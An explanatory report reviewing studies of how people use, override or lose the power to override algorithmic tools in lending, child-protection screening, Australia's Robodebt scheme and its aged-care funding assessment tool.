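After July, officers seem to have made better use of what they learned about families and businesses, and hometown ties did much less damage. The company relies on loan officers to travel to remote areas and check on the customer officers there, so the smaller loss on loans in those areas may mean that the loan officers were supervising more carefully. These are the changes one would hope for when officers have to answer for defaults.

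Other problems got worse. Officers who were behind on approvals did more harm than before, perhaps because half their evaluation still depended on volume. They also added less value when assessing borrowers with other loans and during busy hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on quality made officers rely less on the AI system and tired them out. An officer who expects blame for a default may want to examine everything personally, including the data the system handles better.

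The policy may not have caused all of these changes. The company separated the loan department from the department that solicits applications at about the same time, and no group of officers stayed under the old rules for comparison. By July the officers also had six more months of experience with the AI system. They may have become more skilled at judging which comments from applicants to take seriously, but greater care would produce the same pattern. Nobody measured how well they judged loans without the AI system's recommendation.

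### The applicants nobody can follow up

The company says that privacy law prevents it from keeping information on rejected applications, so the study covers only approved loans. The 61% figure is therefore the share of approved loans that the AI system had initially rejected, not the share of AI rejections that officers reversed. Officers may have upheld thousands of other rejections that the study doesn't include.

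Chen and colleagues argue that the missing applications don't affect their comparison. According to the company, officers rarely turned down anyone the AI system had approved, so nearly all the missing applicants were people both had rejected. If so, the profit from these applicants would have been the same under either arrangement. This is a fair defence of the estimate of the officers' added value.

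Repayment data on loans that officers approved against the AI system's advice don't show how well the officers chose among all the applicants it rejected. If an officer approves ten sound businesses and turns away ninety equally sound ones, only the ten good decisions appear in the data. This also limits staff training, because officers eventually learn which borrowers failed to pay but never which rejected applicants would have paid. To give them that feedback, a lender would have to approve a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise reject, and accept some losses.

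### Letting lenders adjust a credit line

Researchers can compare rules for overriding a tool more reliably in experiments, because they choose who gets which rule. The lending experiments measured joint decisions by person and tool, but none tested whether using the tool had left people better or worse at judging loans alone.

In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 suppliers that sell goods to other businesses on credit and so, like banks, have to decide how much to lend each customer. The suppliers subscribed to a platform that used a neural network to score each customer from 0 to 100 and recommend a credit line. At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider to move the recommended line up or down. It came with instructions to use the slider to add their own expertise and private information.

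Over the next three months, lenders with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and the expected quality of their lending improved compared with the control group's. This gain came only from lending to private companies with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other customers, the two groups did about equally well. This fits the Chinese findings, since a supplier who regularly deals with a business that discloses little publicly is likely to have information that the neural network lacks.

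Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, those with the slider had riskier lending than the control group but also received more new orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that these suppliers were knowingly accepting some risk to win sales, while the neural network was trained only to predict whether customers would pay on time. An override can therefore make sense for the firm even if it looks like a mistake by the tool's measure. A firm that wants to audit overrides has to decide in advance which results count.

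The control group could already depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, not people with an AI system acting alone. Three months is also short for judging credit risk. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

### Showing the reasons, or only yes or no

An officer who may overrule a tool still has to recognise when it is wrong. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu ran a field experiment to test whether it helps to show evaluators the algorithm's reasons. They also varied how much information evaluators had about each loan application. People and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the benefit varied between the four conditions.

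Lu explained the result in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was very accurate, and evaluators improved on it by correcting a fairly small number of errors. Seeing the algorithm's reasons made them more selective about when they disagreed, though they didn't disagree much more often. They did best when they noticed that the reasons were inconsistent. For example, an algorithm might recommend approval even though most of the factors it highlights count against the borrower. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

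Most of the benefit went to creditworthy applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected. Lu said the collaboration reduced these wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of borrowers who defaulted. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, likewise found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company did better when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The two papers share two authors and vary the same two factors, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

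In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) improved decisions by showing people less detail about an AI system's score. They asked 150 loan specialists to review simplified versions of real applications, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision. Some had no AI help, some saw the score as a probability, and others saw only whether it was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

Suppose the AI system gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying. If correct approvals and correct rejections are worth the same, the specialist should approve anyone above 50%. A specialist who has a slightly bad feeling about the application, or who distrusts computers, may reject it anyway. If the screen shows only that the chance is above 50%, the specialist can't tell this applicant from one with a 90% chance, and is more likely to approve both.

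Specialists who saw the signal at the 50% threshold were right four percentage points more often, and decided about 7% faster, than those who saw the full probability. They were right six points more often than those without AI. The other thresholds didn't work as well, so a lender can't expect the same benefit from arbitrary red, amber and green bands.

This worked because, in this experiment, the specialists' own reading of an application didn't help to predict repayment once the AI system's score was known. The ideal specialist would therefore have followed the score every time. Dreyfuss and Hoong say the four-point gain closed 40% of the gap to that ideal, which implies the AI system alone would still have been about six points more accurate than specialists with the best signal. If accuracy were all that mattered, the lender would do better to remove the override.

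The yes-or-no signal could do harm where officers interview applicants and learn information the AI system doesn't have. Their knowledge matters most in close cases, and the signal doesn't show which cases are close. It also gives officers less to learn from, because "above 50%" tells them only whether they agreed with the system, while a probability and a list of reasons would let them compare its assessment with their own. That is a reason to expect explanations to be better for skill, but no experiment here tested it.

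### Giving bankers the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, had 27 experienced bankers at a large German savings bank assess loans before seeing an AI system's risk rating. The bankers judged borrowers in order to advise customers on whether to invest in other people's personal loans, but did not approve the loans themselves. Each banker rated the risk of ten loans and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise their answers. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers would have to think about the rating.

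The bankers shifted their judgments partway toward the AI system's, and their final recommendations matched its own 70% of the time. They were right three percentage points less often than the AI system alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say didn't compromise the quality of the advice. However, their published figures imply a 95% interval from about eight points worse to two points better, so a loss large enough to matter to a bank is still quite possible. The bankers' cases also came from only 24 loans.

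The researchers then offered advice on ten of the loans to customers visiting the bank. Customers followed advice from a banker working with AI more closely than advice from AI alone, especially on riskier loans. They followed it about as closely when the researchers described it as coming from a banker and didn't mention the AI system. A further online experiment suggested that people found a human adviser emotionally reassuring. It didn't suggest that they expected the combination to be more accurate. The joint advice and the AI system's advice were each right on seven of the ten loans.

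## Using risk scores without surrendering judgement: child protection

Like the Chinese lender, child protection agencies employ staff who have information about a case that a statistical model lacks. But mistakes do more harm here. An unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family, and a missed one can leave a child in danger. Several American counties give staff a risk score and leave the decision to them. Researchers have studied Allegheny County in Pennsylvania especially closely, partly because a software fault there displayed wrong scores for two and a half years.

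### From the phone call to the decision

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The process starts when someone, often a teacher or relative, calls the county's hotline about a child. A screener questions the caller, then searches a county database for the children and adults involved. The database covers earlier reports, criminal justice and mental health treatment. After entering the details of the new report, the screener runs the tool, which displays a score from 1 to 20.

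The score comes from two statistical models built from the county's records of reports between 2010 and 2014. One predicts whether the county will remove the child from home within two years, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. The tool displays the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. For example, if the only child scores 15 for a new report and 17 for removal, the screener sees 17. Each step on the scale covers about 5% of cases, so a score of 20 means the predicted risk is in roughly the top 5%, not that harm is almost certain.

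The screener then recommends investigating the family, closing the report or sending someone to find out more, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool sets the default to investigation, and only a supervisor can override this, with written reasons. A high score for a new report doesn't count towards this rule, so the tool can show a 20 for a family without triggering it. The tool can also display a default not to investigate. The law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, whatever the score.

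Screeners did respond to the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that before the tool arrived, the county investigated 65% of the families who would have met the threshold of 18, compared with 77% afterwards. For other families, the share fell from 61% to 49%. Investigations also became somewhat more productive. The share that led the county to offer services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that led it to reopen an earlier case from 11% to 16%.

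### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

For some families, the software read zeros where the database held real information about their history. This usually made the score too low. The fault lasted until February 2019. The screeners didn't know about it, but they could still see the correct records.

In an earlier paper with the same main title, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigations of families whose scores were too low seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half led to services, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

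Screeners could have produced this result without noticing that a score was wrong. Before the tool existed, they were already more likely to investigate families it would have scored highly. If they kept judging by the call and the records, that pattern would have continued whatever score the tool showed. The figures are good evidence that screeners still used their own judgement, but weaker evidence that they could tell a good score from a bad one.

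The fault also didn't affect families at random. Fogliato and colleagues found that families with too-low scores were more likely to need services than families whose correct score was the same. Nobody can say how many more of them the county would have investigated if the screen had shown the correct score.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode the tool in 34% of all cases where it set the default to investigation, and in 43% of cases where it did so by mistake. That difference could easily be due to chance, because Fogliato and colleagues counted only 41 mistaken defaults, and the 95% interval around 43% runs from about 28% to 58%. Their analysis also hints at automation bias. The county tended to investigate families with a mistaken default more often than similar families without one, and those investigations less often led to services. Staff may therefore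 have followed too many mistaken defaults, even if they resisted them more than correct ones.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found a similar imbalance in a larger set of 14,475 reports. Among reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations, the county was 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only 4 points less likely when it was too high. Screeners may find it easier to spot risk that the score missed, or may prefer to investigate when in doubt. The comparison also doesn't account for the size of the errors, and the too-high scores may have been off by less.

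De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners could compensate for the fault mainly because they had the phone call and the full records as well as the score, and because many had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault by showing a blank history for a family with a long one. But it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the records, and they would then have missed more of the errors.

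### How newer screeners used the score

If screeners needed experience from before the tool to catch bad scores, the county's protection against those scores would weaken as the screeners with that experience left. Cheng and Chouldechova looked for an effect of this experience in 28,736 reports that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven were seniors, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the county introduced the tool and at least 300 after. Sixteen were juniors, who had started after then. The rest were mostly temporary staff.

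Juniors' decisions followed the score more closely than seniors' did. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points when a senior handled the report and 1.1 percentage points when a junior did, after adjusting for the allegations and the family's characteristics. Over the whole scale, that comes to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors.

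Seniors were more likely than juniors to investigate at every score. The published estimates imply a gap of nearly 10 percentage points for a family with a score of 1, shrinking to about 4 for a family with a score of 20. Juniors may have been too easily reassured by a low score, or seniors may have been investigating too many families. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of maltreatment that could settle this. Supervisors said they sometimes gave seniors the more complex cases, which may explain part of the gap.

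Juniors compensated for the fault as well as seniors did. For reports that did not default to investigation, a too-low score was associated with a rise in the chance of investigation of about 15 percentage points for juniors and 14 for seniors. This offers some reassurance about never-skilling among new staff, though nobody tested how well they would screen reports without a score.

### What screeners know and what stops them using it

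For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors. The staff described information that lets them improve on a score. In one case, the father's record seemed to have pushed the score up, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the score didn't account for. Screeners also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each report can raise the score even if the child is in no danger.

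They knew much less about the tool itself. The county had deliberately told them little about how it worked, because it worried that they might adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. So some experimented by running the score with and without a particular relative, and others guessed scores before looking. Their guesses were often right, but some of their theories were wrong. For example, several believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, but the model lowers it for each additional child.

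A game in which screeners guess the risk score before they see it makes them commit to a judgement and gives them feedback, but it teaches them to predict the score rather than what will happen to the child. It could help them notice an odd score, as long as they don't start to treat the score as the right answer.

Some staff also felt pressure not to use the knowledge they had. Managers held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the default to investigate, and no one knew how many overrides were too many. One employee explained why they went along with high scores: "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". The written reasons for overrides were partly meant as feedback on the tool, but staff said managers usually ignored this feedback or explained why the score was right. Some staff had stopped giving feedback and believed they now disagreed with the tool less often.

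A manager therefore can't tell from a fall in overrides alone whether the scores have improved, staff have come to trust them, or staff have given up challenging them. Interviews have limits too. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers then saw them switch from closing a report to investigating it because the score was high, though not high enough to trigger the default.

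### Recorded discussions in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses meeting transcripts rather than people's recollections. In the 41 meetings, held in Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. A random subset of the reports went to teams that could see a score from a similar tool. The paper appeared in January 2026, but the meetings were recorded soon after the county introduced the tool, before the pandemic moved them online.

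The teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached an initial view before looking at the score. They moved on if the score matched their view. Otherwise, they usually explained why the tool must be wrong, for example by saying that it gave too much weight to old problems or had no data on a recent divorce. Teams changed their decision in only two cases, both times from closing the report to investigating it, after seeing scores of 16 and 20.

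Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely disregarded those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another said mid-range scores were useless. Allegheny screeners had the same complaint about scores from about 10 to 14. Disregarding these scores is partly reasonable, because the predicted risk changes little between neighbouring scores in the middle of the scale. But in Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and even those with a 20 had only a 35% chance, so a mid-range score didn't mean a middling chance of removal. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score.

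The teams' explanations for overruling the tool were often sensible. For example, they closed four reports because social workers or counsellors were already helping the families. But Eiermann and colleagues didn't follow the children to find out whether the teams or the tool had been right. The teams also never questioned a score that agreed with them. If the tool and the team made the same mistake, for example by underestimating the danger to a child with no previous reports, the score would only have made the team more confident.

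Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions. But with so few reports, the published estimate is uncertain enough that the odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high for a score of 20 as for a score of 1.

### A trial that followed children to hospital

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether a score helps children. The trial included 4,681 children in another large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of the households, the teams could look up a score predicting whether the county would remove the child within two years. A household stayed in its original group if the county received another report about it.

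The tool summarised records that the teams could already look up, and took no account of the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to use it but didn't require them to. Meeting notes show that teams used it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records from across the state. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. The 95% interval runs from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which is narrowly statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. When they counted visits instead, the difference was 13% and could more easily be due to chance. All six components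 were lower, which makes a real benefit more plausible, but this is one trial with results close to the threshold for statistical significance, so it needs repeating.

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who didn't. They didn't do it by following the score, since they became no more likely to investigate families with high scores. The county investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score.

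The score may have helped by changing what the teams discussed. According to the meeting notes, when the score was available, the teams talked more about what it left out, such as who lived in the household and what had changed since earlier reports. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, including those where the team had said it was unsure. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history let the teams concentrate on the new allegation. Meetings didn't get noticeably shorter, so any time saved presumably went into discussing other things.

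The timing of the score may help explain why it seems to have had more influence here than in Douglas County. In the trial, a team member read out the allegation, then the score, and the team discussed the case afterwards. The Douglas County teams had already formed a view by the time they saw the score and mostly defended it, like the veterinary radiologists who rarely revised their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. Eiermann and colleagues looked for changed decisions, though, and a score that redirects a discussion before anyone has decided wouldn't produce any. The counties also differed in other ways, so a trial would have to vary the timing within one agency to settle whether it made the difference.

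The improvement was in decisions that social workers made with the tool. Grimon and Mills estimate that these decisions were also better than the tool's would have been alone, but the estimate relies on statistical modelling because the law didn't allow a comparison group in which the tool decided alone. They found no clear sign that the social workers became more skilled.

There is no clear sign of deskilling either. The same staff decided cases with and without the score, so the control group shows how well they worked unaided during a period when they were using the tool on other cases, as in the Polish colonoscopy study. If their unaided judgement had been getting worse, the benefit of having the score should have appeared to grow. The benefit was about the same for children who entered the trial in its early, middle and later stages, and disappeared only for the last quarter, whom the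 researchers could follow for the shortest time. But these estimates are imprecise, and learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

Staff in Pennsylvania's Northampton County responded more directly to high scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 children's referrals, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This is more evidence that a score can improve joint decisions, though later reports measure harm less directly than injuries do. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in later reports, even though hospital visits fell.

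### Racial disparities and what the score predicts

Critics warn that these tools can reproduce past discrimination because they learn from records of whom the authorities investigated. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues compared the share of reports the county investigated with the share it would have investigated if it had just picked the reports with the highest displayed scores.

| | At least one Black child in the report | Other reports | Gap in points |
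|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 |

Staff therefore kept the gap smaller than the tool would have made it, though no smaller than before. They did this by considering things other than the score, not by overriding it more often for one group. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate, because the table doesn't show which children were in danger. Grimon and Mills also cite evaluations of similar tools that found that disparities narrowed.

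In one trial, the risk score may have helped staff correct a racial disparity in their decisions. Teams working without the score were far more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. This difference largely disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

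The tools are also criticised for what they predict. Only the county can remove a child, so a model that predicts removal is partly predicting the county's own behaviour. One Allegheny screener pointed out that the county's involvement with a family makes removal more likely. Screeners also said that their job was to judge whether a child was safe now, not what might happen over two years. In the control group of the Colorado trial, children with higher scores had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment, which partly answers the criticism. The score there reflected real danger to children, even if it left out the latest allegation.

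Allegheny County says the tool adds information and "does not replace clinical judgment", according to Kawakami and colleagues. The county designed the two-year prediction to complement screeners' focus on immediate safety. In 2018, it added broad allegation categories to the model at the screeners' request and removed public welfare records.

The county's defence depends on staff being free to disagree with a score, because families can't contest it. The Associated Press reported that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores. If a score is high because of a jailed father or a feud between parents, the screener and the supervisor may be the only people who can correct it before an investigator visits.

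## Removing the power to overrule: welfare debts and aged care in Australia

Allegheny County's screeners can act on what they know when it conflicts with the score, but staff in two large Australian programmes lost that power. One, nicknamed Robodebt, sent people demands to repay welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. The other has set older people's home-care funding since November 2025. Both were built on fixed rules, not machine learning, and both are largely cases of substitution.

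### How Robodebt turned honest reports into debts

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, pays unemployment benefits fortnightly, and recipients must report what they earned each fortnight. The tax office held a total from each employer, often for the whole year. Centrelink compared the two sets of records to look for overpayments. If they didn't match and the recipient hadn't explained why, the Robodebt software spread the employer's total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and recalculated the benefit from those figures.

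Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $100. (The real rules were slightly more complicated.) A casual shop worker earns $1,300 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. Then the shifts stop. From January to June, the worker truthfully reports no earnings, receives 13 payments of $500, and owes nothing.

The tax office has a record of $16,900 for the year, which comes to $650 when spread over 26 fortnights. Someone earning $650 would have been entitled to

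500 − 0.5 × (650 − 100) = $225

so the software calculates an overpayment of $275 in each of the 13 fortnights, and the worker gets a demand for $3,575. Averaging works reasonably well for someone with a steady wage, but people who move on and off benefits often don't have one.

### The checks that disappeared

For years before Robodebt, Centrelink compared its records with tax data and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, a compliance officer looked through the person's file for an explanation and asked the person for payslips. For example, a shop worker's payslips would have settled the matter by showing that the work ended in December. If no payslips arrived, the officer could use legal powers to get records from the employer or a bank. Officers resorted to averaging income only in limited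 circumstances.

This was slow work, and Centrelink investigated only about 20,000 mismatches a year. In a trial that began in July 2015, officers stopped routinely asking employers for records, and recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. In 2016 an online system took over most of the remaining steps, and by the end of that year the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. If someone didn't reply, or accepted the tax office's total without realising how the software would use it, the software averaged their income and raised a debt, usually without an officer examining the case.

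Staff who still handled cases noticed mistakes. For example, the software could count one job twice if the tax record used the employer's company name and the recipient had reported its shopfront name. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission that the new process stopped staff from making the checks that would have caught such errors. Taylor wrote to the head of the department in early 2017, and other staff went to their union or to journalists. The department later brought people back into parts of the process, but it kept averaging income as the fallback until November 2019.

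That month, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato. By law, the benefit depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an annual total can't show. The court later said the government had wrongly claimed more than $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $750 million of it. The government refunded the money, settled a class action for $112 million and agreed in 2025 to pay a further $475 million.

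The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet said no change was necessary. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government quoted this verdict at the start of its response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

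Compliance officers' ordinary checks had stopped most bad calculations from becoming debts. Once those checks were gone, the person who received the demand was usually the first who could notice an error. Giving officers an override would not, however, have made income averaging lawful.

### How the aged care tool sets funding

The Integrated Assessment Tool is a digital questionnaire linked to two algorithms. A trained assessor visits or phones an older person and records their health, mobility and circumstances, using whichever of 11 standard clinical tests are relevant. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing help under the Support at Home programme. The other assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) describes the funding algorithm as rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*.

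Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law show how the funding algorithm works. It has three layers, which consider first what the person can do, then how well their existing help meets their needs, and finally "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities. The government's published rules set out the first two layers but leave out the regression equations, or statistical formulas for combining several factors, that make up the third.

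Assessors can also type notes in their own words. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, told a Senate hearing in 2026 that these notes help the assessor write a support plan but don't feed into the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. A note about something that no scored question covers therefore won't affect the person's funding.

An assessment delegate makes the formal decision but can't change the funding level either. When Senator David Pocock asked at the hearing what the delegate was for, Atkinson called the role "a point of check and balance" and said it ensured that assessors had filled in the tool as their training required. Staff therefore decide whether the answers describe the person accurately, but no longer whether the funding level suits that person.

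### When the override disappeared

This change is hard to date because policy, law and staff guidance changed at different times. The Senate evidence and the released documents give the following sequence.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Assessors can override the result in a small trial with actors playing older people. |
| April 2023 | A three-month national trial begins and collects 22,002 assessments. The final role of human decision-makers remains open. |
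| Before the 2024–25 budget | The government decides to remove the override, according to the Senate hearing. |
| 14–20 October 2025 | Senior officials exchange emails about the override and the limits of delegates' authority. |
| 31 October 2025 | A new manual tells assessors not to change a person's level of ongoing home support. |
| 1 November 2025 | The new Aged Care Act and Support at Home take effect. |

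The most likely explanation is that the budget decision became binding only through the rules made under the new Act, and that the staff guidance was updated last. According to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power* (2026), early departmental guidance had said assessors would have an override. The rules set criteria for each funding level, and the department concluded that they do not let assessors assign a different level. A petition called *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says other released emails show that the department warned the minister about this three days before the rollout.

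Assessment organisations learned of the new manual the day before it took effect. In its talking points for phone calls to them, the department described the change as a clarification but also said that the circumstances for an override "are now limited". The override function stayed in the software because assessors still need it to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life support. The department said it would monitor how staff used the function and raise improper use with the organisations through contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted.

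Removing the override also went beyond what the department's own consultants had examined. Taylor Fry, which reviewed the data from the 2023 trial, advised that it was prudent to run this kind of system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. The firm judged whether the data were good enough for a tool that would work alongside funding assessments. Its review did not cover whether the tool would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

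The department completed more than 200,000 assessments with the questionnaire in 2024–25 and used them to revise the algorithm before the November 2025 rollout. But HelloCare reports that, according to evidence at Senate estimates hearings, nobody had trialled the final version before then.

### The government's case and the objections

The government argues that human discretion had made the old system unfair. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs received very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of the home-care packages that assessors approved were at the highest of the old system's four levels, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in need seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some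 people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent if they can't find a care worker.

However, an algorithm that treats everyone alike can still fail a whole group. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress quickly, because the tool had rated some of their needs as less urgent than they were. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, said that some patients had been assessed as needing less care as their condition worsened. An assessor with the power to override the tool could have corrected those results one by one, but the flaw might then have taken longer to discover.

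Consistency also depends on the people who enter the data. Assessors conduct about 24% of assessments by phone, where they can't watch someone get out of a chair. Pugh said the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it", and the department maintains that assessors still exercise clinical judgement when they fill it in. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* objects that the department forbids assessors to correct the tool's mistakes, then blames them for those mistakes. The department had anticipated this objection, and its internal list of likely questions includes one that begins "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". According to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said publicly that the algorithm did not replace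 assessors, but workers disputed this.

Another criticism, made in Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*, is that the errors of the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them, even though each test is a validated measure. If each test were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only about 57% of cases (0.95 to the power of 11). This figure exaggerates the problem, since few people need every test and a small error in one may not change the funding level. But it shows why validating each test isn't enough to validate the final result.

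### What the reviews can and cannot show

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. (These categories leave 65 cases unexplained.)

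Reviewers therefore changed 59% of the decisions that they either upheld or altered. People mostly ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong, so this figure isn't the tool's overall error rate. The government cites the small number of requests as evidence that the tool works. If assessments continued at the previous year's pace, fewer than 1% led to a request. But critics point out that many older people and their families find the review process difficult or don't know about it.

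The reviews may also miss the errors that matter most to this dispute, because reviewers presumably have to apply the same rules as delegates. If so, they can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not a rule that gives the wrong funding level for correct answers. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These may well be real mistakes, but a collection of complaints can't show how common they are.

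The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, began an investigation in April. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted at the time that the investigation would cover complaints about the tool rather than the algorithm itself. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the report, published on 26 October. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, but did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong.

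The Ombudsman's report also connects the tool to Robodebt, finding that the department had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such systems. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

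A year earlier, an official had written in one of the released emails that the algorithm was "not a black box model", so independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because a formula may be simple enough for experts to check but they still need to see it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, though the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce people's results.

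### Restoring the override, or editing the answers

In June 2026 Ruston introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's results. It would also require decision notices to explain how the assessor's judgement contributed, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment. The Senate passed it on 2 July with the support of the opposition, the Greens and Pocock, as reported in The Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026).

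According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the override would apply when an assessor believes the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. Allegheny's screeners compensated better for scores that were too low than for those that were too high, so human judgement may help most when the tool underestimates. But an override that can only raise funding will also raise costs, and an assessor in someone's living room may find it hard to refuse. If assessors explained each decision in writing, the department could at least look for the regional differences Pugh described.

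The government let staff correct the algorithm's inputs but not overrule its result. Previously, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finished it, even if someone later found an error. From 29 June, delegates could send an assessment back for changes and see both the original and the revised result, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this "a potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies". The government also added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding doesn't seem to match the person's needs, but there too staff can change only the inputs.

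These functions should help when an assessor has entered a wrong answer. If the answers are right and the funding level is wrong, staff can get a different level only by making the answers less accurate. Some of the German loan consultants did this with CleverLoan. The temptation could be stronger here, because the department has also started to show assessors how their answers affect the result. Allegheny County withheld this kind of information from its screeners because it feared they would make such adjustments. The department could check for the problem by looking at which answers change between the original and revised versions, and whether the revised funding level is nearly always higher.

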